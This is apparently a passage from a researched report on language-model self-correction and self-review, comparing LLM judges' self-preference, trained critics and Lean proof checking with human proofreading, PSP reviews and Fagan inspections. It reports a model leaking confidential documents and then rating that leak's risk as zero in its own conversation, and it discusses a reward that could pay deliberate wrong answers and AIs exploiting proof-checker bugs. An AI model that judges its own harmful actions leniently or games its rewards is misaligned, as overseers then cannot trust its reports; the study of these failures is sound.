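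This 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that believes a wrong answer might choose it whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge vote again. Only the extra votes for its own answer count as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

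On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. In one set, GPT-4's average probability of voting for its own inferior summary was 47%, 23 points lower than for other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still favoured their own answers. Llama-3.3-70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers to factual questions than for other models' wrong answers, though this result rests on only 58 questions. With the control applied, most of the apparent favouritism fits the first explanation, that judges do badly on questions they could not answer themselves.

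Models can miss their own mistakes even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether a piece of code would pass particular tests, then ran the code to check their answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it would pass if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 got 97% of all its verdicts right, so this ratio compares fairly small error rates. GPT-5's own code is also likely to fail the tests GPT-5 understands least, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether it favours its own code or misunderstands the tests. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 is least likely to catch the errors it makes itself.

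Recent models still show this pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the models' rankings of their own answers were more accurate than the other models' rankings.

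Models favoured their own answers slightly less when they were told who wrote each one, so the bias did not depend on labels. A more likely cause is that a model uses the same standard to write an answer and to rate it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) supports this explanation. It finds that model judges overrate text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it, and a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict.

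### Rating the same action in different places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. They presented each action either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own turn. Models tended to rate actions more favourably in their own turn. Taste cannot explain this difference, because the text being rated was the same.

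Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate its own code changes, some of which fixed the problem and some of which did not. They measured how well the ratings separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Compared with the new conversation, its ratings rose more for broken code than for working code.

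GPT-5 had the knowledge to judge this code, because it did so almost perfectly in a new conversation. When Khullar and colleagues put GPT-5's code in Claude Sonnet 4's turn and asked Claude to rate it, the score stayed at 0.99, so the code's place in the conversation was not enough to cause the drop. In this experiment, the judgement got worse only when the model rated its own code in its own turn. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10.

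Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 0 out of 10 in the conversation where it had leaked them, but rated the same leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias, although reasoning models show almost none of the blind spot Tsui found. The two experiments probably measure different failures. Tsui's models did not start checking their work, while the models in Khullar and colleagues' study checked when asked but judged it leniently.

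### Anchoring and agreement-seeking

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which a model's earlier answer or reasoning biases its review towards the same conclusion. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested part of this idea by giving models advice after their first answer and letting them choose again. Models that could see their first answer tended to stick to it, even when the advice contradicted it. The effect disappeared when the experimenters presented that answer as another model's.

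If any visible answer had affected the model equally, changing the answer's apparent author would have made no difference. So this looks more like attachment to a model's own choice than plain anchoring. This is compatible with the weak effect of labels in Khullar and colleagues' study, where the code was already in a user's message and a label had less to change. The advice experiment also concerned answers, not long chains of reasoning. Experiments that remove the conversation test more directly whether a model's earlier reasoning misleads its later review.

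Agreement-seeking is a tendency to give the response a user seems to want. It might lead a model to approve work the user hopes is finished, or to withdraw an answer the user seems to doubt. It does not explain the blind spot Tsui found, because the models corrected errors in the user's turn far more often than errors in their own, and a model that tried to agree with users would leave their errors alone. It fits better with GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy after "Are you sure?", but that experiment did not separate agreement-seeking from treating the question as evidence of a mistake.

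### Rejecting good work

GPT-5.2 showed the opposite fault and gave up too much of its own correct work. GPT-4 did the same in graph colouring, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 on HLE. The experiments did not show whether these models judged their own work more harshly than others' work, because the models did not review anyone else's correct answers.

In the medical study, which seems to be a clearer case, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale than the other judges did. Yet it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, and above 94% of the competing answers. Ansari and colleagues point out that judges use the scoring scale differently, so Terra was probably a strict marker in general and still favoured its own work. GPT-4's votes against its own news summaries also don't settle whether it favours its own work, because Roytburg and colleagues counted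 only cases where the judge's own answer was worse, and a good reviewer should reject those.

A prompt that makes a model more suspicious of its work could lead it to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers. Every item in *Self-Correction Bench* contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure whether "Wait", which produced an 89.3% improvement, also makes models abandon correct answers.

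## When does self-correction work?

GPT-4 did far better at graph colouring when a program checked its answers. Most successful self-correction similarly depends on giving the model a better assessment of its answers than it could produce alone, either while it works or earlier, during training.

### Evidence from outside the model

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that self-correction has succeeded more clearly with extra information from outside the model than without it. For example, a test suite can show which inputs make a program return the wrong result. A search engine can return a document that contradicts a date the model gave, and a calculator can replace a product the model guessed. None of this evidence depends on how confident the model was.

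The evidence has to contain enough information for the model to act on. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which strong models saw test cases without the desired outcomes and could not correct their code. Tests that the model writes itself, as in *Reflexion*, are only partly external. Running them shows what the program does, but the model chooses the expected results, so if it misreads the task, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

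Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can fix them. They had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the error or reported that there was none 52.9% of the time.

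To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers cut each faulty solution off just before its first wrong step, had the model rewrite that step until it came out different, and let it continue from there. They did not tell PaLM 2 that it had made a mistake. This repaired 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired 5% to 22%, so on four of the five puzzles about half the gain came from just trying again.

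Restarting at the true error also spoiled up to 11% of right answers, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. For a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is probably too pessimistic. It assumes the method spoils right answers at the rate seen in a sample of 45, where it spoiled 3, and a model that is right 99% of the time would presumably take fewer faulty steps.

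In practice, something has to locate the mistake before the model can correct it. In simulations, correction fixed more answers than it broke on most puzzles once mistakes were located with about 60% to 70% accuracy. When tested on puzzles it hadn't been trained on, a small model located mistakes better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the mistake in a maths solution even when they can see a correct one.

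### Training a model to revise

A developer can also use the external signal during training and do without it afterwards. Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they asked it to check and revise its answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Training it to imitate examples of revision hardly helped, with the best version gaining 1.8 points on its second attempt. Some versions learned to leave almost every answer alone. Others learned to fix the original model's mistakes, but after training they made different ones.

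Their method, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The model attempted each problem twice, and an answer key gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In the first stage, only the second attempt earned a reward, and a penalty kept the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This gave the model practice at revising before it could settle for a good first answer and no changes. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for progress. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total was

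reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 2, staying wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right answer costs 1. Taken literally, this pays the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that it did so. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0% on MATH, and on the programming test HumanEval it fell by only two problems out of 164.

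After training, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4% on MATH and from 52.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues describe the MATH result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. On MATH, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounts for 14.4 of those 15.6 points. On HumanEval, it also learned to fix more wrong answers, correcting its answers to 15.2% of all problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9%.

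A fairer baseline is a model trained the same way to give one good answer, which scored 61.8% on MATH. The second attempt scored 2.6 points higher. Revising solutions before voting also worked better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions and then voting raised it by 10.5.

### Correction during reasoning

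Current reasoning models often check their work before answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The phrases appeared in 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Such a phrase doesn't show that the check achieved anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models on five maths tests and marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but unlike many of the prompted reviews described earlier, the extra reasoning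 helped every model.

These figures exclude corrections the model made before it reached an answer, which is when self-correction seems to work best. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67.1% of corrections before the first solution were genuine. After the first solution, 64.2% changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in another 31.1% of cases the model declined to correct the error. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports similar results for checks made after an answer. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all of them formatting problems, while another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

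Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on reasoning cut off at different points. Training on reasoning with six candidate answers made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on reasoning with one. Nearly all of the difference was in their first answers. Training on examples with a lot of checking can evidently make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at correcting wrong answers.

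### Training a critic

A developer can train the reviewer instead of the author. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code to help human raters. To get code with known errors, they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

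CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Both tests are imperfect, because the planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data and a person had already noticed the natural ones.

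CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of the false claims, and these teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Every program in these two test sets contained a known bug, so the results don't measure how often CriticGPT rejects correct programs.

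McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT found some errors that people had missed, but the comparison favors it because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the complaint was wrong or too minor to matter much.

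Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find faults in written mathematical proofs without inventing any. The verifier gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and earned more reward the closer its score was to an expert's. But it could still give a bad proof the right score because of a fault that wasn't there. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement too. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the verifier was trained to earn high scores from this same model, the true improvement may be smaller.

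When the model that wrote the proofs also assessed them in the same reply, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an accurate assessment of it. The model could then earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rated the proof as worthless, but nothing if it rated the same proof as perfect.

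For hard contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and rewrote the best, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 reviews. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and reviewed the proofs, so review can be useful even when the writer and reviewer share weights. But this took special training and thousands of reviews per problem, far more than asking a chatbot to check its answer.

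### When checking is easier than finding

A reviewer can be useful even if the author is bad at revising. Instead of revising a rejected answer, the author can start again without seeing it. Suppose the author has a chance *p* of getting a particular question right on any attempt. The repair probability is then *p*, the damage probability is 1 − *p*, and the earlier formula becomes

change in accuracy = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*)

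Starting again after a rejection raises the author's expected accuracy on a question whenever the reviewer rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, unless the author always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. In the first section's invented example, where the reviewer had *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, revising lowered the author's accuracy from 95% by about 3.6 points. If every question were equally hard, starting again after the same verdicts would raise it by about 2.4 points.

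In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain from its own verdicts in this way. They drew 128 answers per question from each model and had the same model check them. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers.

The gap varied greatly between tasks. On factual questions it was below 1 point for every model. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A short program can check a Sudoku grid almost instantly, so this result supports Stechly and colleagues' objection that how hard a task is for a computer doesn't determine how hard it is for a language model. Models also couldn't keep improving by learning from their own verdicts. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers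 the models themselves had approved, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds.

They also found that the gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, grew with the computation used in a model's initial training. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that the newest reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. They suggest that these models already do most of the useful checking while solving the problem. Math and logic tasks generally benefited most from verification.

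Facts are a more complicated case than Song and colleagues' result suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, models learning invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with sports scores and share prices. But models in these tests had to reject an altered version of a fact. Song and colleagues' test is closer to self-critique because models had to reject their own wrong answers, which they are more likely to find plausible. Models that learned a new answer to an old question also went on accepting the old one, so a self-check might approve an outdated fact.

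### A checker that the author cannot persuade

A formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, all the way down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if the rules allow it, however confidently the step is explained.

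On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The company's model Claude had written it as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that in a day, but one independently written program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

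A checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models helped people find several in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being told to try. Still, the communities used several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption added to make it work.

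The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The example uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would at least make a proof impossible, but a statement that is mistakenly too easy could have a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

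For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof was of exactly that statement. Other results are harder to assess. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Another company's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

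Software tests leave more room for error than a formal proof does. They cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and a program can pass every test without doing what its user wanted.

| Condition | How it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tool judges the answer | The verdict does not depend on the author's beliefs | GPT-4 solved 88% of Blocksworld problems with a plan checker and 55% with its own verdicts |
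| Someone supplies the error's location | The author restarts at the right step | Tyen and colleagues: 18–44% of wrong answers repaired, against 5–22% from a random step |
| Training rewards good revisions | The model spoils fewer right answers and may repair more wrong ones | Kumar and colleagues: 60.0% to 64.4% on MATH |
| The model has not yet reached an answer | It can still change course | *FoE*: 67.1% of corrections genuine before the first solution, under 5% after it |
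| Training rewards accurate criticism | The critic finds real faults and invents fewer | Shao and colleagues: 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, with heavy computation |
| The model checks better than it solves | It can discard bad answers and try again | Song and colleagues: 8.8% to 25.8% on Sudoku, under 1 point on facts |
| A proof has a trusted formal statement | A kernel checks every step | Lean and Mathlib communities: 17 million lines certified in a day |

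## How well do people review their own work?

Programmers' detailed records of their real mistakes show that authors can find a good share of their own errors if they follow a method. Writing advice often warns that authors miss their errors because they read what they meant to write, but the evidence for this is mixed for typing mistakes. If the warning is right, people have something like the blind spot that Tsui found in language models.

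### Proofreading your own essay

In 1993, two psychologists asked students to write about student life for 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later, the students looked for errors in one of three texts: their own essay, another student's essay they had never seen, or another student's essay they had already studied in a version without errors. A typical error was "student like" for "student life".

Students were worst at proofreading their own essays, scoring about 20% below students who had studied someone else's essay and also knew it well. But each condition had only ten people, and the deficit disappeared in a second experiment that left two weeks between writing and proofreading. The psychologists concluded that the problem was probably extreme familiarity with the text rather than authorship itself.

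Milder familiarity with a text usually helps people proofread it. *Proofreading familiar text* (1984) reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. In experiments from 2005, typing out a passage made people faster and more accurate when they later proofread it. Writing an essay from the information in the passage made them faster but no more accurate, so composing text may cancel part of the benefit of familiarity.

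An experiment in 2009 found the opposite of the 1993 result. A computer program replaced small words such as "of" with other real words, which a spelling checker would accept, in a passage each person had written and in one by someone else. People found more of the errors in their own passage, apparently because a strange word stands out in a familiar text. Changing the look of the text seemed to weaken this advantage, so the common tip to proofread in a different font may make some errors harder to spot. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a particular letter in their own essay and in someone else's, and they missed it less often in their own. This suggests that writers do look at the words on the page, although searching for a letter is different from proofreading.

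In 2022, another group tracked people's eye movements as they proofread. Their first experiment nearly repeated the one from 1993 and found no difference between people's own essays and other people's. In the second, people studied their own essays to make the text extremely familiar, and the group found only a weak effect that was not statistically significant. People who spent longer on the text found more errors, whoever had written it.

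So the evidence that authors are bad proofreaders comes largely from one small experiment, and even there the effect disappeared after two weeks. None of these experiments tested deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the subject. An author can read every word correctly and still miss that kind of mistake, whereas someone who types "like" for "life" knows the right word and only has to notice the wrong one.

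### Reviewing code with a checklist

Watts Humphrey, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the Personal Software Process (PSP) to help programmers improve by measuring their own work. A programmer using the PSP designs a program, reviews the design, writes the code, reviews it, compiles it and runs unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. For every defect, the programmer records its type, the steps that introduced and removed it, and how long it took to fix.

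Both reviews are personal reviews, which authors make before anyone else sees the work. Authors also make them before compiling and testing, so they have no new evidence about whether the program works. This makes personal reviews the closest human counterpart to intrinsic self-correction. The important difference is that authors also use a checklist, based on their own records, of the kinds of defect that give them the most trouble.

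Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, recommend taking a break of an hour to a day before a review, printing the code and reading no more than 200 lines an hour. The programmer reads the whole program once for each item on the checklist, looking only for that item and marking any other defects for later. Marking a printout also keeps the programmer from stopping to fix each defect.

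Vallespir and Nichols analysed records from PSP courses taught between 2005 and 2010. They used data from the last three of eight programming exercises, when the 92 engineers in their sample were applying the full method. The table shows, as average percentages, where the engineers found their defects.

| Step that introduced the defect | Found in design review | Found while coding | Found in code review | Found in compiling | Found in unit test |
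|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 53.4 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| Coding | – | – | 62.0 | 16.6 | 21.4 |

Engineers found 53% of design defects in design review and 62% of coding defects in code review. About a quarter of design defects and a fifth of coding defects remained until unit test. However, these are shares of the defects they eventually found. Defects that survived unit test aren't in the records, and students on these courses often ran only the minimum tests.

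Vallespir and Nichols estimate that if unit tests found half the defects that reached them, the reviews found about 43% of design defects and 51% of coding defects. They cite industry data in which unit tests found only about 30%. At that rate, the reviews would have found 33% of design defects and 41% of coding defects.

Code review did much worse on design mistakes, finding only 24% of the known design defects that reached it. The same person had already missed most of these in the design review, so they were probably harder to find than average. Vallespir and Nichols also point out that design defects differ in kind from coding defects, which makes them more likely to escape a code review. Many coding defects are simple slips. In an earlier analysis of PSP data, included in *TSP Symposium 2012 Proceedings* (Nichols, Tasistro and colleagues, 2012), about 40% of coding defects were syntax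 errors, which break the programming language's grammar.

The claim that these reviews come "at no cost" needs qualifying. Finding and fixing a coding defect took an average of 14.4 minutes in unit test and 1.9 minutes in code review, but the second figure leaves out reading time because the PSP counts the time to find a defect in a review as zero. When Vallespir and Nichols divided all the time spent on each step by the number of defects it removed, code review took 27.7 minutes per defect, unit test 38.9 and design review 41.8. By this measure, code review is still faster than unit test, though by much less than the sevenfold difference between the first two figures, and design review is slightly slower.

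Reading speed also matters. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk's 2009 paper, *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used two sets of PSP records covering 371 and 246 programs. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in programmers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews found nearly two-thirds of defects and code reviews more than half. The programmers chose their own speed, so part of the link may exist because careful people both read slowly and find more defects.

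### Self-review and inspection in the same organisation

The course exercises were small enough to finish in an afternoon, and no colleague checked the results. *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018) gives figures from working projects in three organisations, where programmers reviewed their own code before colleagues inspected it. The study was mainly about static-analysis tools, which scan code for known patterns of error, but the teams also logged what each kind of review found.

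The next table gives the average share of defects that each stage removed, out of those present at that stage. It again counts only defects that were eventually found. Speeds are in lines of code per hour of staff time, excluding repair time.

| Organisation | Removed by author's review | Removed by colleagues' inspection | Speed of author's review | Speed of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (16 projects) | 25% | 65% | 332 | 64 |
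| C (14 projects) | 25% | 32% | 126 | 161 |

In both organisations, authors found a much smaller share of their own defects than engineers on the PSP courses appeared to. One likely reason is that the organisations checked the code more thoroughly afterwards. Across all its projects, Organisation B recorded 4,002 coding defects. Authors found 1,204 of these (30%) by reviewing their own code, and inspections found another 2,160. If the defects found by inspection had stayed hidden, the same reviews would have appeared to find 65%. Unit tests would have caught some of them, so 65% is too high, but a personal review clearly looks more effective when little checking follows it.

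Colleagues' inspections at Organisation B took about five times as much staff time per line as the authors' code reviews, so colleagues may not be the far better reviewers that the figures suggest. The inspections removed 2,503 defects of all kinds, against 1,317 for the code reviews, so by a rough calculation the authors found more than twice as many per hour of reading. The authors also reviewed first, when the easy defects were still there.

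In Organisation C, inspections took slightly less time per line than the authors' own reviews, and the gap between the two shrank to 7 percentage points, within the margin of error. Some of inspection's advantage in Organisation B may therefore come from extra reading time. Still, the inspectors in Organisation C did at least as well as the authors on defects the authors had already missed, which suggests that a second person adds something besides time.

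Reading speed explained almost none of the difference in how well authors' reviews worked across Organisation B's projects, although about half of them went faster than 200 lines an hour. This doesn't refute Kemerer and Paulk, because an average for a whole project can hide differences between its programmers. How well a project's programmers reviewed their own code was a much better predictor of its inspection results. Nichols and colleagues expected this link because reviewing and inspecting code use similar skills.

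This comparison includes no measure of false alarms, but Organisation B's records do contain something close to the damage that self-correction causes in models. Programmers' reviews of their own code removed 1,317 defects, and the programmers later traced 32 new defects to those reviews, about one for every 41 removed. By contrast, when GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since a program can contain many defects and an exam question has one answer. The programmers also counted only the new defects that someone later noticed. Even so, they seem to have left most of their working code alone.

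Organisation A's programmers removed 14% of defects in their own reviews, and inspectors removed 68%. This is not a fair test of self-review, though it looks like the strongest evidence against it, because the programmers ran a static-analysis tool during their reviews. Nichols and colleagues believe the tool found all the defects that these reviews removed. They would expect a good personal review to find more, so the reviews may have become less effective if the tool replaced the programmers' own reading. They recommend running such tools after people have finished reading the code.

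### When people don't know the work is theirs

Finding a typing error mostly takes careful looking, but to find a bad argument in their own work, authors have to doubt something that seemed convincing a short time ago. In a 2016 paper called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people doubt an argument more readily when they think it came from someone else.

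In two experiments, people solved short reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged other participants' answers and arguments on the same problems. In one case, the researchers showed them their own argument as if it were another person's, and told them that they themselves had given a different answer. Some people noticed the switch. Of those who did not, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not just rejecting every argument that seemed to be someone else's.

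These percentages probably overstate how much of their own work people would reject if they could always judge it as a stranger's. The people who noticed the switch may have remembered their reasoning better or believed it more firmly than those who missed it. And those who missed it thought they had given a different answer, so some may have rejected the argument to defend that answer.

Even with those reservations, the result points to a different problem from the one in the proofreading experiments. Many of these people had not found fault with their reasoning when they wrote it, but could do so without a long wait once they believed it was someone else's. Labels saying who wrote the work had much less effect on the models that Khullar and colleagues tested.

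### What carries over to a language model

Waiting is the hardest part of human self-review for an AI model to copy. Vallespir and Nichols warn that programmers who review too soon may see what they expect to see, while those who wait too long may forget what they meant. A break of up to a day lets some of the expectation fade while the programmer still remembers the intention. Within one conversation, a model's draft and its visible reasoning stay in the text that the model processes, so a pause of any length changes nothing. A new session can remove the reasoning, but it also removes any intention that the task and the draft don't record.

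Language models probably also make different errors from programmers. Personal reviews work best on slips that the author recognises on sight, which make up a large part of programmers' coding errors. A current language model seldom misspells a word or forgets a bracket, so more of its mistakes are likely to resemble the design defects, which even careful authors often missed. The fact that people find 50% or 60% of their own coding defects is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would find in its own work.

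The checklist is easier to transfer. A model does not normally remember its mistakes from one conversation to the next, but a developer can record them and turn them into specific instructions. In Bohnet and colleagues' planning experiment, step-by-step checking instructions helped far more than a general request to verify the plan, which suggests that this kind of detail matters.

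## How does a Fagan inspection work, and what did it find?

Most software inspections follow some version of a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the early 1970s. Fagan came from hardware engineering, where a design error could mean scrapping a whole batch of parts. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls that teams of hardware engineers reviewed designs that had already passed exhaustive testing and still found many defects. He moved to software in 1971 and tried the same thing on program designs and code. Over three and a half years, he varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results, and refined the process until it stopped improving. He published it in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*.

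### From overview to follow-up

A team inspects the detailed design before anyone writes code from it, then inspects the code after it compiles without errors but before unit testing. By then the compiler has caught the syntax errors, so inspectors face a harder mix of errors than programmers do when reviewing their own code.

Fagan recommended a team of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder who turns the design into a program, and the tester. The moderator runs the inspection and needs to be a competent programmer but not an expert on the program being inspected. If one person both designed and coded the program, that person acts as the designer, and a coder from a similar program takes the coder's role.

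The table shows the steps, with Fagan's suggested speeds for systems programming (operating systems and the like).

| Step | Who does it | Purpose | Design | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Designer and team | Explain the work | 500 lines an hour | Not needed |
| Preparation | Each member alone | Understand the work | 100 lines an hour | 125 lines an hour |
| Inspection | Whole team | Find errors | 130 lines an hour | 150 lines an hour |
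| Rework | Designer or coder | Fix errors | 20 hours per 1,000 lines | 16 hours per 1,000 lines |
| Follow-up | Moderator | Confirm the fixes | – | – |

During preparation, team members study a ranked list of the most common errors from recent inspections and a checklist of clues to each type. One item on the code checklist asks whether a test checks the right condition, for example X = ON rather than X = OFF. The checklist resembles the one in PSP but draws on everybody's past errors instead of one programmer's. Fagan later dropped the checklists because software tools could find many of the items on them, and he wanted people to concentrate on errors that would otherwise turn up in testing or in use.

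At the meeting, a reader paraphrases the work piece by piece, covering all the logic and following every branch at least once. The others ask questions. As soon as the team recognises an error, the moderator writes it down with its type and severity, and the reader continues. Sessions last no more than two hours because Fagan found that most teams detected fewer errors after that, and teams hold at most two sessions a day.

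The moderator issues a written report within a day. After the author fixes the errors, the moderator checks that every one is resolved. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Otherwise, the moderator can check the fixes alone or call the team back.

Fagan put the total time for inspection at 90 to 100 person-hours for a team of four. The speeds he gave imply about that much for 1,000 lines of design, and about 75 person-hours for 1,000 lines of code.

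### What the author does and doesn't control

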